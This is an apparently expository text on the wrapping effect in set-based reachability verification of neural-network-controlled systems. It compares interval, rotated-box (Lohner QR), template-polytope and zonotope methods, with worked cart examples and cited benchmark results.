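The plant is stable even without the controller, which only speeds up its return to zero. The goal is to find a box that no trajectory can leave, with x₁ between -ξ₁ and ξ₁ and x₂ between -ξ₂ and ξ₂. A box meets this condition if no state on any of its sides can move outwards.

The *naive input-output* method lets the control take any value in its range over the whole box. At the state (0, ξ₂), it allows u = 3ξ₂, the value the controller would use at the opposite side. The state then moves outwards, whatever the proportions of the box. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller like an adversary.

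For each side, the *interconnection-based* method uses only the controls that can occur there. On the top side, x₂ equals ξ₂, so the controller's damping term is fixed at -3ξ₂. But the method still takes the worst cases of the plant's +x₁ and the controller's -3x₁ separately, which gives 4ξ₁. The interaction-based method first combines them into -2x₁, which gives only 2ξ₁.

The growth rates come from the same small-time-step calculation as in the previous section. In all three cases, ξ₁ changes at the rate -2ξ₁ + ξ₂, and only the rate for ξ₂ differs.

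| Method | Rate of change of ξ₂ | Boxes that no trajectory leaves | Long-run size of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive input-output | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | none | grows like e^{2t} |
| Interconnection-based | 4ξ₁ - 5ξ₂ | ξ₁/ξ₂ from 1/2 to 5/4 | shrinks like e^{-t} |
| Interaction-based | 2ξ₁ - 5ξ₂ | ξ₁/ξ₂ from 1/2 to 5/2 | shrinks like e^{-1.44t} |

The true set shrinks like e^{-3t}. The interaction-based method has no dependency loss or relaxation error in this example, so the gap between 1.44 and 3 is due to wrapping. The damping here is strong enough for the boxes to shrink despite the wrapping. For the double integrator it is too weak, and the boxes from the interaction-based method (the column of tightest boxes) grow by 7.4% per step.

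Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even the tightest possible interval bounds on the dynamics can leave an error proportional to the size of the initial set. They split the set into pieces to reduce this error, and cite the wrapping effect as the reason for doing so.

One experiment used a double integrator controlled by a trained network with 15 hidden neurons, starting from a square with sides of 0.5 and running for five steps. A coarse adaptive splitting took 0.10 seconds and gave a final enclosure of area 0.062. A finer one reduced the area to 0.0099 but took 1.76 seconds. The method of Everett and colleagues, with uniform splitting, took 3.1 seconds to reach about the same area. The two methods use equivalent one-step bounds for linear plants, so the difference in time probably comes mostly from the splitting and the implementation.

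Relaxation error returns when the plant is nonlinear, because the interaction-based method then needs bounds on the plant's partial derivatives over the whole box, and these bounds loosen as the box grows. In a test on a bicycle model steered by a network with 200 hidden neurons, the method was more accurate than the interconnection-based one over short times but deteriorated over longer ones, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to the derivative bounds. Wrapping and relaxation error therefore amplify each other, since wrapping enlarges the box, which loosens the relaxation and so enlarges the next box.

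*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) still starts each step from a new box. Akinwande and colleagues instead analyse the plant and network jointly over all steps, which preserves correlations that a sequence of boxes would lose.

### When ReLUs switch inside the set

So far the network has been linear on the whole set. A ReLU neuron's output switches between zero and its input along a line in the plane of states, or along a flat surface in higher dimensions. If this line crosses the current set, the loop follows a different linear formula on each side.

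The cart's single neuron shows what happens. Lower its constant b from a large value to 0.3:

$$u = \max(0,\, 0.3 + s) - 0.3, \qquad s = -0.4p - 0.8v.$$

The motor can now push to the left with an acceleration of at most 0.3. In the starting square, the neuron switches off where 0.4p + 0.8v exceeds 0.3. This cuts off the upper right corner, which contains carts that need harder braking than the motor can give. The loop there is

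$$p' = p + v - 0.15, \qquad v' = v - 0.3,$$

while the rest of the square still follows the matrix A.

The two formulas agree along the switching line, so the image stays in one piece but bends there. Its corners, in order, are (-0.70, 0.10), (0.10, -0.30), (0.475, -0.175), (0.85, 0.20), (0.10, 0.20) and (-0.10, 0.30). The outline turns inwards at (0.10, 0.20), so the image is not *convex*, which means that some straight lines between two of its points pass outside it. For example, the point halfway between (-0.10, 0.30) and (0.85, 0.20) is a state that no cart can reach.

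Some of the change is true growth, because weaker braking widens the cart's actual range of positions after one step from 1.40 to 1.55.

Relaxation error appears as well. The neuron's input z = 0.3 + s ranges from -0.3 to 0.9. A common relaxation bounds the ReLU below by z and above by the straight line between its values at the two ends. The control then lies between s and 0.75s + 0.15. Optimising over the square with these bounds gives the correct range for the next position but a range of -0.3 to 0.5 for the next velocity. The true maximum velocity is 0.3, so the computed velocity range is a third too wide before wrapping has any effect.

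Even if the tool handled the ReLU exactly, a convex enclosure would still fill in the dent, because every convex shape that contains the image must also contain the unreachable halfway point. In this example the dent is small. The image has an area of 0.484, the smallest convex set around it 0.522, and the interval hull 0.93, so most of the surplus comes from the box. But filling in the dent is a form of wrapping that rotated boxes, ellipsoids, ordinary zonotopes and convex template polytopes cannot avoid, and the next step transforms the filled-in area along with the rest of the enclosure.

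Cutting the square along the switching line removes both the relaxation error and the dent. The network is linear on each piece, so each piece has a convex image that a tool can compute exactly. But the number of pieces becomes a problem, because every further neuron that switches inside a piece divides it again, and every control step adds more divisions.

*Hybrid zonotopes* store all the pieces in a single description. An ordinary zonotope lets each generator's factor take any value between -1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds binary generators, whose factors can only be -1 or 1, and linear equations that the factors must satisfy. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) includes the background result that a hybrid zonotope with n binary generators is equivalent to a union of 2ⁿ convex pieces.

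Hybrid zonotopes can represent a ReLU network without any error. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), each neuron contributes one binary generator, four continuous ones and three equations, and the reachable sets of a linear plant under the network are also hybrid zonotopes. This eliminates wrapping, dependency loss and relaxation error, but the description grows with every step. If each step adds the network's generators again, the 15-neuron benchmark has 75 binary generators after five steps, which allow about 4 × 10²² combinations. Most of these contain no states, but the tool has to rule them out when it checks the set against a barrier.

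Smooth activation functions and nonlinear plants curve the image of a set instead of folding it. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) encloses such images in sets with curved boundaries. The method approximates each neuron by a polynomial and bounds the approximation error, so its enclosures can follow a dent in the image without a separate piece for every neuron that switches.

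## Can turning the box or adding faces stop the growth?

Turning the box or adding faces can stop the extra growth from wrapping when the loop is linear and its matrix is known. A box that turns with the set grows at nearly the same long-run rate as the true set, and adding a few well-chosen faces can give a similar result. Both remedies are harder to apply with a neural network in the loop, because the loop's matrix varies from state to state.

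### Coordinates that move with the set

A rotated box has the form c + Q[y]. Here c is the centre, [y] is an ordinary box around zero, and the columns of the matrix Q are the directions of the edges. Suppose the loop is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + z, where z is a disturbance from a small box around zero. If Q' holds the edge directions for the next step, the new box must contain

$$y' = (Q'^{-1}AQ)\,y + Q'^{-1}z.$$

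The enclosure is valid for every invertible Q', but a bad choice makes it loose. Plain boxing always uses the identity matrix as Q'.

The obvious choice is Q' = AQ. The matrix in brackets is then the identity, so [y] keeps its size while A transforms the edges of the enclosure. After k steps the edges are the columns of Aᵏ, and without disturbances the enclosure is exact. This is called the *parallelepiped method* because the enclosure is a slanted box.

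Its weakness is the second term. For the coasting cart with a time step of one second, the columns of Aᵏ are (1, 0) and (k, 1), which are only about six degrees apart by the tenth step. Suppose a gust then changes the velocity by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the slanted coordinates, a velocity change of v becomes the pair (-10v, v), and the program stores the two numbers as independent intervals, [-1, 1] and [-0.1, 0.1]. Converted back, these intervals allow position errors of up to 2 metres, although the gust has not yet changed the cart's position.

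When the eigenvalues differ in size, the method inflates errors exponentially. For Neumaier's matrix, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, both columns of Aᵏ turn towards the stretching direction, and the factor by which the method inflates a new error quadruples with each step, exceeding 10⁹ by step 15. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, note that the method suits pure rotations but that otherwise its matrices tend to become nearly singular after a few steps. In their two-variable example, the enclosures are reasonable for the first few steps but far too large by the ninth.

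Eigenvectors are another natural choice of axes, since each coordinate then evolves independently. They work well when all the eigenvalues are real and the eigenvectors are not too close together. For an oscillating system, real coordinates leave the rotating two-by-two blocks described earlier, which still cause wrapping. Rauh and colleagues remove this wrapping by switching to complex coordinates, but the removal is complete only for linear systems without repeated eigenvalues.

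### Lohner's QR method

Lohner's solution, in a 1988 thesis, was to let the box turn but keep its edges perpendicular. A *QR factorisation* writes a matrix as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The first column of Q points along the first column of the original matrix. The second is as close as possible to the direction of the original second column while staying perpendicular to the first, and so on.

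Start with Q equal to the identity. One step then runs as follows:

1. Multiply the current edge directions by the loop's matrix: M = AQ.
2. Factorise the result: M = Q'R.
3. Move the centre: c' = Ac.
4. Compute the new box: [y'] = R[y] + Q'ᵀ[z].
5. If a safety check needs ranges for the original coordinates, compute them from c' + Q'[y'], but do not restart from them.
6. Continue with c', Q' and [y'].

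Inverting Q' takes no arithmetic, because its columns are perpendicular unit vectors and its inverse is therefore its transpose. For the same reason, expressing a new cube-shaped disturbance in the turned coordinates widens it by at most a factor of √n in n dimensions, or about 1.41 in the plane.

The cart with the two-neuron network shows the method at work. Its initial box has half-widths of 1 and 1, and there is no disturbance. In the first step M is A itself, and

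$$Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.832 & 0.555 \\ -0.555 & 0.832 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.901 & 0.416 \\ 0 & 0.277 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new half-widths are 0.901 + 0.416 = 1.317 and 0.277. In the second step,

$$AQ_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.347 & 0.832 \\ -0.416 & -0.277 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.640 & 0.768 \\ -0.768 & 0.640 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.542 & 0.746 \\ 0 & 0.462 \end{pmatrix}.$$

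The half-widths become 0.542 × 1.317 + 0.746 × 0.277 = 0.920 and 0.462 × 0.277 = 0.128. The largest possible position is 0.640 × 0.920 + 0.768 × 0.128 = 0.69. This is below the barrier at 1, whereas plain boxing gave 1.19, so turning the box is enough to prove the cart safe at this step. The bound then falls to 0.20 and later to 0.18.

After one step, however, the turned box allows velocities up to 0.96, while both the true set and the plain box stop at 0.50. The true set is a slanted parallelogram, so a box with perpendicular edges cannot fit it exactly and includes extra states.

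The order of the columns also matters, because only the first is sure to keep its exact direction. Nedialkov and colleagues mention sorting the columns by decreasing length. At the cart's second step, this would swap the two columns, making the velocity bound exact (0.63) but loosening the position bound from 0.69 to 0.93. Multiplying each length by the box's width in that direction before sorting gives the order used in the calculation above.

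### Why a triangular matrix helps

The widths of [y] still follow a matrix of absolute values, |R|, so the method still discards signs. In a full matrix, such as the cart's, one coordinate can correct another through feedback, and discarding a sign turns that correction into amplification. In a triangular matrix such as R, the second coordinate affects the first but not the reverse, so discarding signs can't create a feedback loop.

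The diagonal of R therefore sets the long-run growth. Nedialkov and Jackson observed that, for a constant matrix A, Lohner's repeated factorisation performs the same calculation as a standard procedure for finding eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues of A all have different magnitudes, the diagonal of |R| converges to those magnitudes, and ρ(|R|) converges to ρ(A).

For Neumaier's matrix, |R| approaches

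$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 10.1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large number that made plain boxes grow tenfold per step remains, but it now multiplies only a shrinking coordinate. In the long run, the turned boxes double at each step, as the true set does.

A pair of complex eigenvalues, like the cart's, is harder to analyse because the two have the same magnitude and the diagonal never settles. Nedialkov and Jackson found that ρ(|R|) then stays at or above ρ(A) when the pair is dominant. Over the cart's first six steps, ρ(|R|) ranges between 0.54 and 1.00, while ρ(A) is 0.5. These single-step values overstate the growth in the widths over many steps, because a large diagonal entry at one step comes with a small one later. Multiplying the matrices shows that the widths shrink like k × 0.5ᵏ, so the remaining wrapping multiplies the widths by a factor that grows only in proportion to the number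 of steps.

With unpredictable velocity changes of up to 0.1 per step, the plain boxes' position bound kept rising by 0.04 per step. Under the same disturbances, and starting from a single known state, Lohner's method gives a bound that can't grow without limit. It peaks at 0.30 in the first nine steps, compared with a true limit of 0.11.

### What the eigenvectors cost

Revol quotes a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson for matrices that have a full set of eigenvectors. Put these eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix V. The part of the bound that comes from the initial set is

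$$w(k) \le \mathrm{cond}(V)\,\rho(A)^k\,w(0),$$

where cond(V), the *condition number*, is the norm of V times the norm of its inverse. It equals 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors of unit length and grows without limit as they become parallel.

The factor cond(V) enters because the growth rate ρ(A) describes the loop only in eigenvector coordinates, where each coordinate is multiplied by its own eigenvalue. Converting a set into these coordinates and back can stretch it by at most cond(V). The eigenvectors of Neumaier's matrix are 8.5 degrees apart, which gives a condition number of about 14. This factor appears once in the bound for Lohner's method, but at every step in Revol's corresponding bound for a fixed set of perpendicular axes, giving (cond(V)ρ(A))ᵏ.

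The formula underestimates the half-widths for complex eigenvalue pairs. For the cart, it gives half-widths that are all below 0.05 at step six, but Lohner's method gives 0.09 for the position, and the discrepancy grows with k. Nedialkov and Jackson are more careful in their summary, where they state the limit for eigenvalues of distinct magnitude. When some magnitudes are equal, they write only that the error is "normally not much bigger" than that of the ordinary method without intervals.

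The QR method can still fail badly, as in an example by Kühn that Nedialkov and colleagues cite. They also study *blunting*, a compromise between Lohner's method and the parallelepiped method in which the edges may slant but a small correction keeps them from becoming parallel. Neither blunting nor the QR method was consistently better across their tests. Blunting did substantially better on a three-variable system dominated by an oscillation and consistently worse on a five-variable system with well-separated real eigenvalues. The size of the correction mattered a great deal, and they found no simple rule for choosing it.

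### Revol's comparison

Revol tested these ideas on random matrices of dimension 10 and 100, adjusted so that the true iteration converges (ρ(A) < 1) but plain boxes diverge (ρ(|A|) > 1). Some matrices were well-conditioned and others were not, and in some the entries differed in size by factors of up to about 10¹⁰. The fixed-coordinate methods factorise A once, by QR or by a *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which finds the directions that A stretches most, and keep the resulting axes throughout. Revol also tested affine arithmetic, an alternative that tracks the set as a sum of line segments and needs more computation.

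The times below are for ill-conditioned matrices with entries of similar size.

| Method | Seconds, dimension 10 | Seconds, dimension 100 | Long-run widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.008 | 0.015 | diverge |
| Fixed QR axes | 0.016 | 0.036 | diverge |
| Fixed SVD axes | 0.016 | 0.042 | diverge |
| Lohner's method | 0.016 | 0.076 | diverge |
| Boxing every k steps | 0.002 | 0.007 | converge |
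| Affine arithmetic | 8.8 | 73 | converge in dimension 10, diverge late in dimension 100 |

Lohner's method computes a factorisation at every step, which takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with n² for a multiplication with fixed axes. In dimension 100, however, it took only about twice as long as the fixed QR axes. Revol recommends rescaling the matrix first and then running plain boxes and Lohner's method side by side. The SVD axes helped mainly in the first iterations with badly scaled matrices.

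In dimension 10, the widths from every method based on a change of axes diverged, growing rapidly after about 30 to 40 steps. With fixed axes, this happens because QᵀAQ is still a full matrix and boxing discards the signs of its entries at every step. The divergence is surprising for Lohner's method, which should eventually converge whenever ρ(A) is below 1.

Revol attributes the disappointing results to the extra interval operations needed to change coordinates. This is plausible for badly scaled matrices. If the entries reach 10¹⁰, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁶ appear below the diagonal of R, where the entries should be zero. An error of 10⁻⁶ below the diagonal and an entry of 10¹⁰ above it form a feedback loop that multiplies widths by 10⁴ every two steps.

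For well-scaled matrices, rounding errors are too small to matter so soon, so the most likely explanation is the recurrence that the article prints for Lohner's method. It factorises RQ from the previous step and uses the new Q as the box's axes. That Q contains only the latest step's rotation, whereas Lohner's axes are the product of all the rotations so far. When the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the rotation at each step approaches zero and the printed recurrence reverts to plain boxing. For example, Neumaier's matrix divided by 2.5 has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2. Lohner's boxes would eventually shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step, while those of the printed recurrence would grow fourfold. It is unclear whether Revol's program followed the printed formula.

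Temporary growth could also look like divergence. In a chain of ten coordinates, suppose each keeps 95% of its own width per step and also receives the full width of the next one. Every eigenvalue is 0.95, but the first coordinate widens for about 180 steps, by a factor of more than 10¹⁰, before it begins to shrink. The convergence results for Lohner's method cover only the behavior after such growth. Revol's tests are therefore weak evidence against the method itself, though they show that a program can easily lose the method's advantage.

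### Ellipsoids and present solvers

Ellipsoids also avoid the problem of orientation, because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. A linear loop without disturbances therefore causes no wrapping. Neumaier worked out an arithmetic for ellipsoids in 1993. Adding a disturbance brings the error back, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid and the program must enclose it in a new one. An ellipsoid also fits a box-shaped initial set poorly. The smallest disc around a square has 1.57 times its area, and in n dimensions the smallest ball around a cube has a radius √n times half the cube's side.

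A ball, the simplest ellipsoid, removes the wrapping caused by rotation. For a differential equation, the *logarithmic norm* of the system's matrix bounds the rate at which the distance between any two solutions can grow, and it can be negative. For a block that rotates at rate ω and scales at rate σ, the logarithmic norm is σ, regardless of ω. In the earlier example with σ = -1/2 and ω = 1, boxes grew 23-fold per turn with very small steps, whereas a ball shrinks 23-fold, exactly as the true set does. But balls handle shear badly. For the coasting cart, the bound on the radius grows 148-fold in ten seconds, while the true set stretches about tenfold.

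Zhang and Yap (2026), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, solve differential equations using logarithmic norms and a nonlinear change of variables, without Lohner's transformation. They prove that their algorithm always halts if the solutions exist, which they describe as a first for problems of this generality. They also report that specialists regard Lohner's method as the best technique against wrapping, nearly four decades after its introduction, although nobody has studied its computational complexity. Lohner's own solver, AWA, has recently been reimplemented in MATLAB, and Rauh and colleagues list VNODE-LP as another solver that uses QR coordinates. The idea of moving coordinates has also been carried over to Taylor models, the main alternative, where it is called preconditioning.

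### Template polytopes

Instead of turning the box, we can cut off its corners. A *template polytope* is the set of points that satisfy c_i · x ≤ d_i for a list of directions c_i, chosen in advance. Only the offsets d_i change from step to step. In a linear loop the new offset of a face is

$$d_i' = \max\, c_i \cdot Ax = \max\, (A^{\mathsf T}c_i)\cdot x,$$

with x ranging over the current polytope. This is a *linear program*, the problem of maximising a linear function over a set with flat faces, and standard software solves it quickly.

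The formula also shows that a face adds no error when Aᵀc_i is a positive multiple of another template direction c_j. In that case, d_i' is the same multiple of d_j, so it is exact if d_j was. If Aᵀc_i is not such a multiple, the maximum lies at a corner of the polytope, where there may be unreachable states.

The cart's next velocity is -p/2, so the velocity bound follows from the position bound. The next position is ¾p + ½v, and the box has no faces that bound this combination directly. Adding a pair of them gives a hexagon. Initially ¾p + ½v is at most 1.25. One step later it is at most 0.69, which becomes the position bound at step two.

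| Step | True set | Plain boxes | Lohner's boxes | Six faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25, 0.50 | 1.25, 0.50 | 1.25, 0.96 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.63 | 1.19, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.79 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.34 | 1.20, 0.59 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.07, 0.10 | 1.20, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.26, 0.18 |

Each entry gives the largest position, then the largest velocity. The hexagon is exact for two steps and loosens afterwards because the template lacks the next direction in the chain, AᵀAᵀ applied to the position axis. Each additional pair of faces along this chain keeps the position bound exact for one more step.

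### How many faces?

If the directions in which a set turns are not known in advance, the natural template is a regular polygon. Suppose that a polygon has m sides at distance r from the centre, and that the system turns it by a small angle t. Each corner lies at an angle of π/m from the nearest face direction and at distance r/cos(π/m) from the centre. After the turn, the face has to move out to

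$$r\,\frac{\cos(\pi/m - t)}{\cos(\pi/m)} \approx r\left(1 + t\tan\frac{\pi}{m}\right).$$

In very small steps these factors compound over a full turn to e^{2π tan(π/m)}.

| Sides | Growth per turn |
|---|---|
| 4 | 535 |
| 8 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 1.9 |

The first row is Moore's rotating square again. Doubling the number of sides roughly halves the growth exponent, so the first few extra faces reduce it the most. To keep the total growth below a factor of two over N turns, the template needs about 28.5 N sides. This number grows linearly with time, whereas the number of pieces needed when splitting the initial set grew exponentially. With larger steps, the error can disappear entirely. An octagon turned by 45 degrees lands exactly on itself, so eight faces are enough to remove the growth from the first example of a turned square.

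The number of faces needed grows quickly with dimension. With 16 sides in the plane, every direction is within 11.25 degrees of a face direction. Covering the sphere of directions equally well takes more than 100 faces in three dimensions and more than 20,000 in six, because each face covers a cap whose share of the sphere shrinks with every added dimension. Each face requires its own linear program at every control step, so an evenly spread template is practical only for small systems. For larger systems, there must be a reason to prefer some directions over others, such as the chain that fixed the cart.

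### Linear programs around a network

Everett and colleagues propagate template polytopes through a neural feedback loop. Their method, Reach-LP, starts from CROWN's linear bounds on the network. For each face, it checks whether a larger control pushes the state towards that face or away from it. It then replaces the network with the worst-case bound, which is the upper bound if towards and the lower bound if away. This leaves a linear function of the state that still includes the controller's damping. One linear program gives the face's offset, with the worst-case sensor noise and disturbance added.

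If the current set is a box, no optimisation software is needed, because the maximum of a linear function over a box is a sum of absolute values. Everett and colleagues report that this formula is about ten times faster and gives the same bounds.

Their main comparison was on a double integrator like the cart.

| Method | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant separately, with CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
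| Network and plant separately, with simulation-guided splitting | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 initial cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.6 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 670 | 12 |

*Reach-SDP*, which Hu and colleagues published in 2020, has the same outer loop but a tighter description of the network. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y - z) = 0. Reach-SDP relaxes such quadratic relations to a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. This makes it about 2,500 times slower than Reach-LP on the double integrator but nearly eight times as accurate. Reach-LP with 16 cells was faster and more accurate than Reach-SDP without splitting.

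The table gives more evidence about dependency loss and relaxation error than about wrapping. The 400-fold drop in error from the first row to the third comes from analysing network and plant together. Splitting then reduced the error 47-fold. Dividing each axis into four parts would cut the surplus from pure wrapping only fourfold in width and at most sixteenfold in area, so much of the gain probably comes from tighter network bounds on the smaller cells. None of the rows isolates the effect of extra faces.

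Everett and colleagues also applied their approach to a six-dimensional quadrotor with noise, a system with 270 states and a plant with polynomial dynamics. For each, the user must supply the face directions or accept a box. In 270 dimensions even a box has 540 faces, and covering the directions evenly is infeasible.

### Choosing new faces as the set moves

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, compute the directions from the network's weights. Their starting point is that an invertible layer y = Wx + b maps the polytope Cx ≤ d exactly onto

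$$CW^{-1}y \le d + CW^{-1}b.$$

The new face directions are therefore the rows of CW⁻¹, just as the edges in the parallelepiped method follow the columns of Aᵏ. For layers that are not square, the method uses the *pseudoinverse*, the closest substitute for an inverse. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its image is flat in some directions, and the method adds a pair of faces for each of these. After a ReLU layer it adds the faces y_i ≥ 0, since the outputs can't be negative. The method does this for the plant and the network separately, then combines the two lists of directions and discards near-duplicates.

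The method computes the offsets of the polytope at step k from the initial box, not from the previous polytope. It chains k copies of the whole loop into a single deep network and maximises the network's output along each direction over that box. A *branch-and-bound* search finds each maximum by repeatedly splitting the box, bounding the maximum on each piece and dropping the pieces that can't contain the overall maximum.

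No step starts from an earlier enclosure, so the unreachable states in one polytope never carry over into the next, and wrapping can't compound between control steps. The adaptive faces only make each polytope fit more closely. The same search with plain boxes would also avoid the compounding, although the boxes would contain more unreachable states.

In a test on the double integrator with a network of 15 hidden neurons, the method took 10.0 seconds and solved 74 optimisation problems, or about 12 faces per step. Reach-LP with adaptive splitting took 1.1 seconds for four faces per step, but its enclosures were considerably looser at later steps. The second test used a quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, followed over 12 steps of 0.1 seconds. The method took 214 seconds and used 426 faces in total, and its polytopes stayed tight throughout.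 Reach-LP took 19 seconds with adaptive splitting, and with uniform splitting it had not finished after 27 hours.

The quadrotor's polytopes have about 36 faces per step, three times as many as a six-dimensional box and far fewer than the 20,000 of an even template. This is good evidence that directions taken from the weights suit the set. However, the test was easy. The initial ranges were at most 0.1 wide in position and 0.0002 in velocity, so few neurons are likely to have switched inside the set.

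Unrolling the network avoids intermediate enclosures but shifts computation to the search, which splits the initial set into pieces. Entesari and Fazlyab warn that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the set's dimension. The unrolled network also gets deeper with every step, and bounds on a deeper network are usually looser before splitting, so unrolling can replace wrapping with relaxation error. Whether it gives tighter results depends on how the tool propagates its bounds, and Entesari and Fazlyab cite work by Chen and colleagues that sets out the conditions.

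## What do zonotopes prevent, and what brings wrapping back?

Zonotopes prevent all wrapping in a linear loop whose matrix is known. Applying a linear map or adding a disturbance to a zonotope gives another zonotope exactly, so the program never has to enclose the result in a larger set. But the zonotope's description gets longer with every disturbance and every neuron that may switch. Tools usually shorten it by enclosing part of the zonotope in a box, which brings wrapping back.

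### Two exact operations

A zonotope has a centre c and generators g₁, ..., g_p, which form the columns of a matrix G:

$$Z = \{\, c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. More generators give a shape with more faces, such as a hexagon for three generators in the plane.

A linear map A sends the point c + Gβ to Ac + (AG)β. The factors β and their range don't change, so the image is exactly the zonotope with centre Ac and generators AG. If the loop then adds a disturbance from a zonotope with centre d and generators H, the result is exactly the zonotope with centre Ac + d and the generators of both, written side by side as [AG H].

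Computing ranges also takes little computation. Coordinate i differs from its value at the centre by at most the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. Checking a barrier in any other direction requires a sum with one absolute value per generator, whereas a template polytope requires solving a linear program.

For the cart with the two-neuron network, the starting square has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and after k steps the generators are the columns of Aᵏ. The range of each coordinate is therefore exact at every step, including the position bound of 0.69 that plain boxes miss at step two. Gusts that change the velocity by up to 0.1 add the generator (0, 0.1) at each step. When the cart starts from a single known state, the position bound never exceeds the true limit of 0.11, compared with the 0.30 that Lohner's rotated boxes reached.

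*Affine arithmetic* uses the same representation but treats each number separately. It writes a quantity as a central value plus multiples of *noise symbols*, which are unknowns between -1 and 1, and different quantities can share symbols. If the cart starts at p = e₁ and v = e₂, then after one step

$$p = \tfrac{3}{4}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2, \qquad v = -\tfrac{1}{2}e_1.$$

The next position is ¾p + ½v, so its coefficient of e₁ is 9/16 - 1/4 = 5/16. The two contributions partly cancel because both terms refer to the same symbol, a cancellation that boxes lose. The symbols are the zonotope's factors β, and the coefficients of each quantity form one row of G.

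### What a neuron adds

Neural networks break this pattern at their activation functions, because the image of a zonotope under a nonlinear function is generally not a zonotope. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact rule to a network's linear layers but has to enclose the output of each nonlinear layer.

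For a ReLU, the enclosure depends on the range of its input z. If z never changes sign, the ReLU is linear on the whole range and the result is exact. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the neuron is *undecided*, and a common choice is the narrowest band with parallel edges that contains the ReLU's graph:

$$\max(0,z) = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\epsilon, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon \le 1.$$

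The symbol ε is new, so each undecided neuron adds one generator.

For the cart whose single neuron limits the push to the left to 0.3, z ranges from -0.3 to 0.9 in the starting square of width 1, so λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.1125. After one step the generators are (0.425, -0.15), (0.35, 0.2) and (0.056, 0.113), where the neuron adds the third. The table compares this zonotope with boxes that use the earlier linear bounds, with z as the lower bound and the chord as the upper bound. Each entry gives the width in position, then in velocity.

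| Step | True set | Zonotope | Boxes with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55, 0.60 | 1.66, 0.93 | 1.55, 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40, 0.57 | 1.70, 0.65 | 1.94, 1.00 |

After the first step, the zonotope is worse than the box. The switching neuron clips one corner of the set, and a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a cut on only one side. The band is also looser than the separate bounds that the boxes use. By the second step the zonotope is better, because it has kept the relation between position and velocity. In this example it replaces wrapping with a somewhat larger relaxation error.

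### How many generators accumulate

A network with two layers of 20 neurons can add as many as 40 generators per control step, or 2,000 over 50 steps. A box-shaped disturbance in n dimensions adds another n per step. The *order* of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, so a two-dimensional zonotope with 2,000 generators has order 1,000.

This is still far more compact than storing the corners. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) estimates how many corners a polytope can collect when a linear loop adds a new input set at every step. By its formula, a set in six dimensions can have more than four billion corners after about 50 steps. Stored as a zonotope, the same set needs about 300 generators.

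Two thousand generators in the plane are only 4,000 numbers, which a program can easily handle once. Memory and computing time become a serious problem for wider networks, longer runs, or tools that split the initial set into thousands of cells and follow each one. Every old generator also has to pass through the loop again at each step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, considered this acceptable only for short runs.

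### Putting the small generators in a box

Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The most common method, described in *Ellipsotopes* (2021), is to enclose some of the generators in a box and use the box's sides as new generators. *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, by Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, gives the usual rule for choosing which generators to box. Each generator's score is the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of those values, and the generators with the lowest scores are boxed. These are short or nearly parallel to an axis, so boxing them enlarges the set only a little.

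Suppose that a zonotope in the plane has five generators:

$$(3,-2), \quad (2,1), \quad (0.4,0.3), \quad (0.1,-0.4), \quad (0.3,0).$$

The five generators have scores of 2, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. To get down to four, the program replaces the last three with a box. The absolute entries of those three add up to 0.8 in the first coordinate and 0.7 in the second, so the box has generators (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.7).

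The two coordinates keep their ranges, ±5.8 and ±3.7 around the centre. The extra area is at the slanted faces and increases the total by 11%, from 48.4 to 53.8. Replacing all five generators with a box would increase it by 77%.

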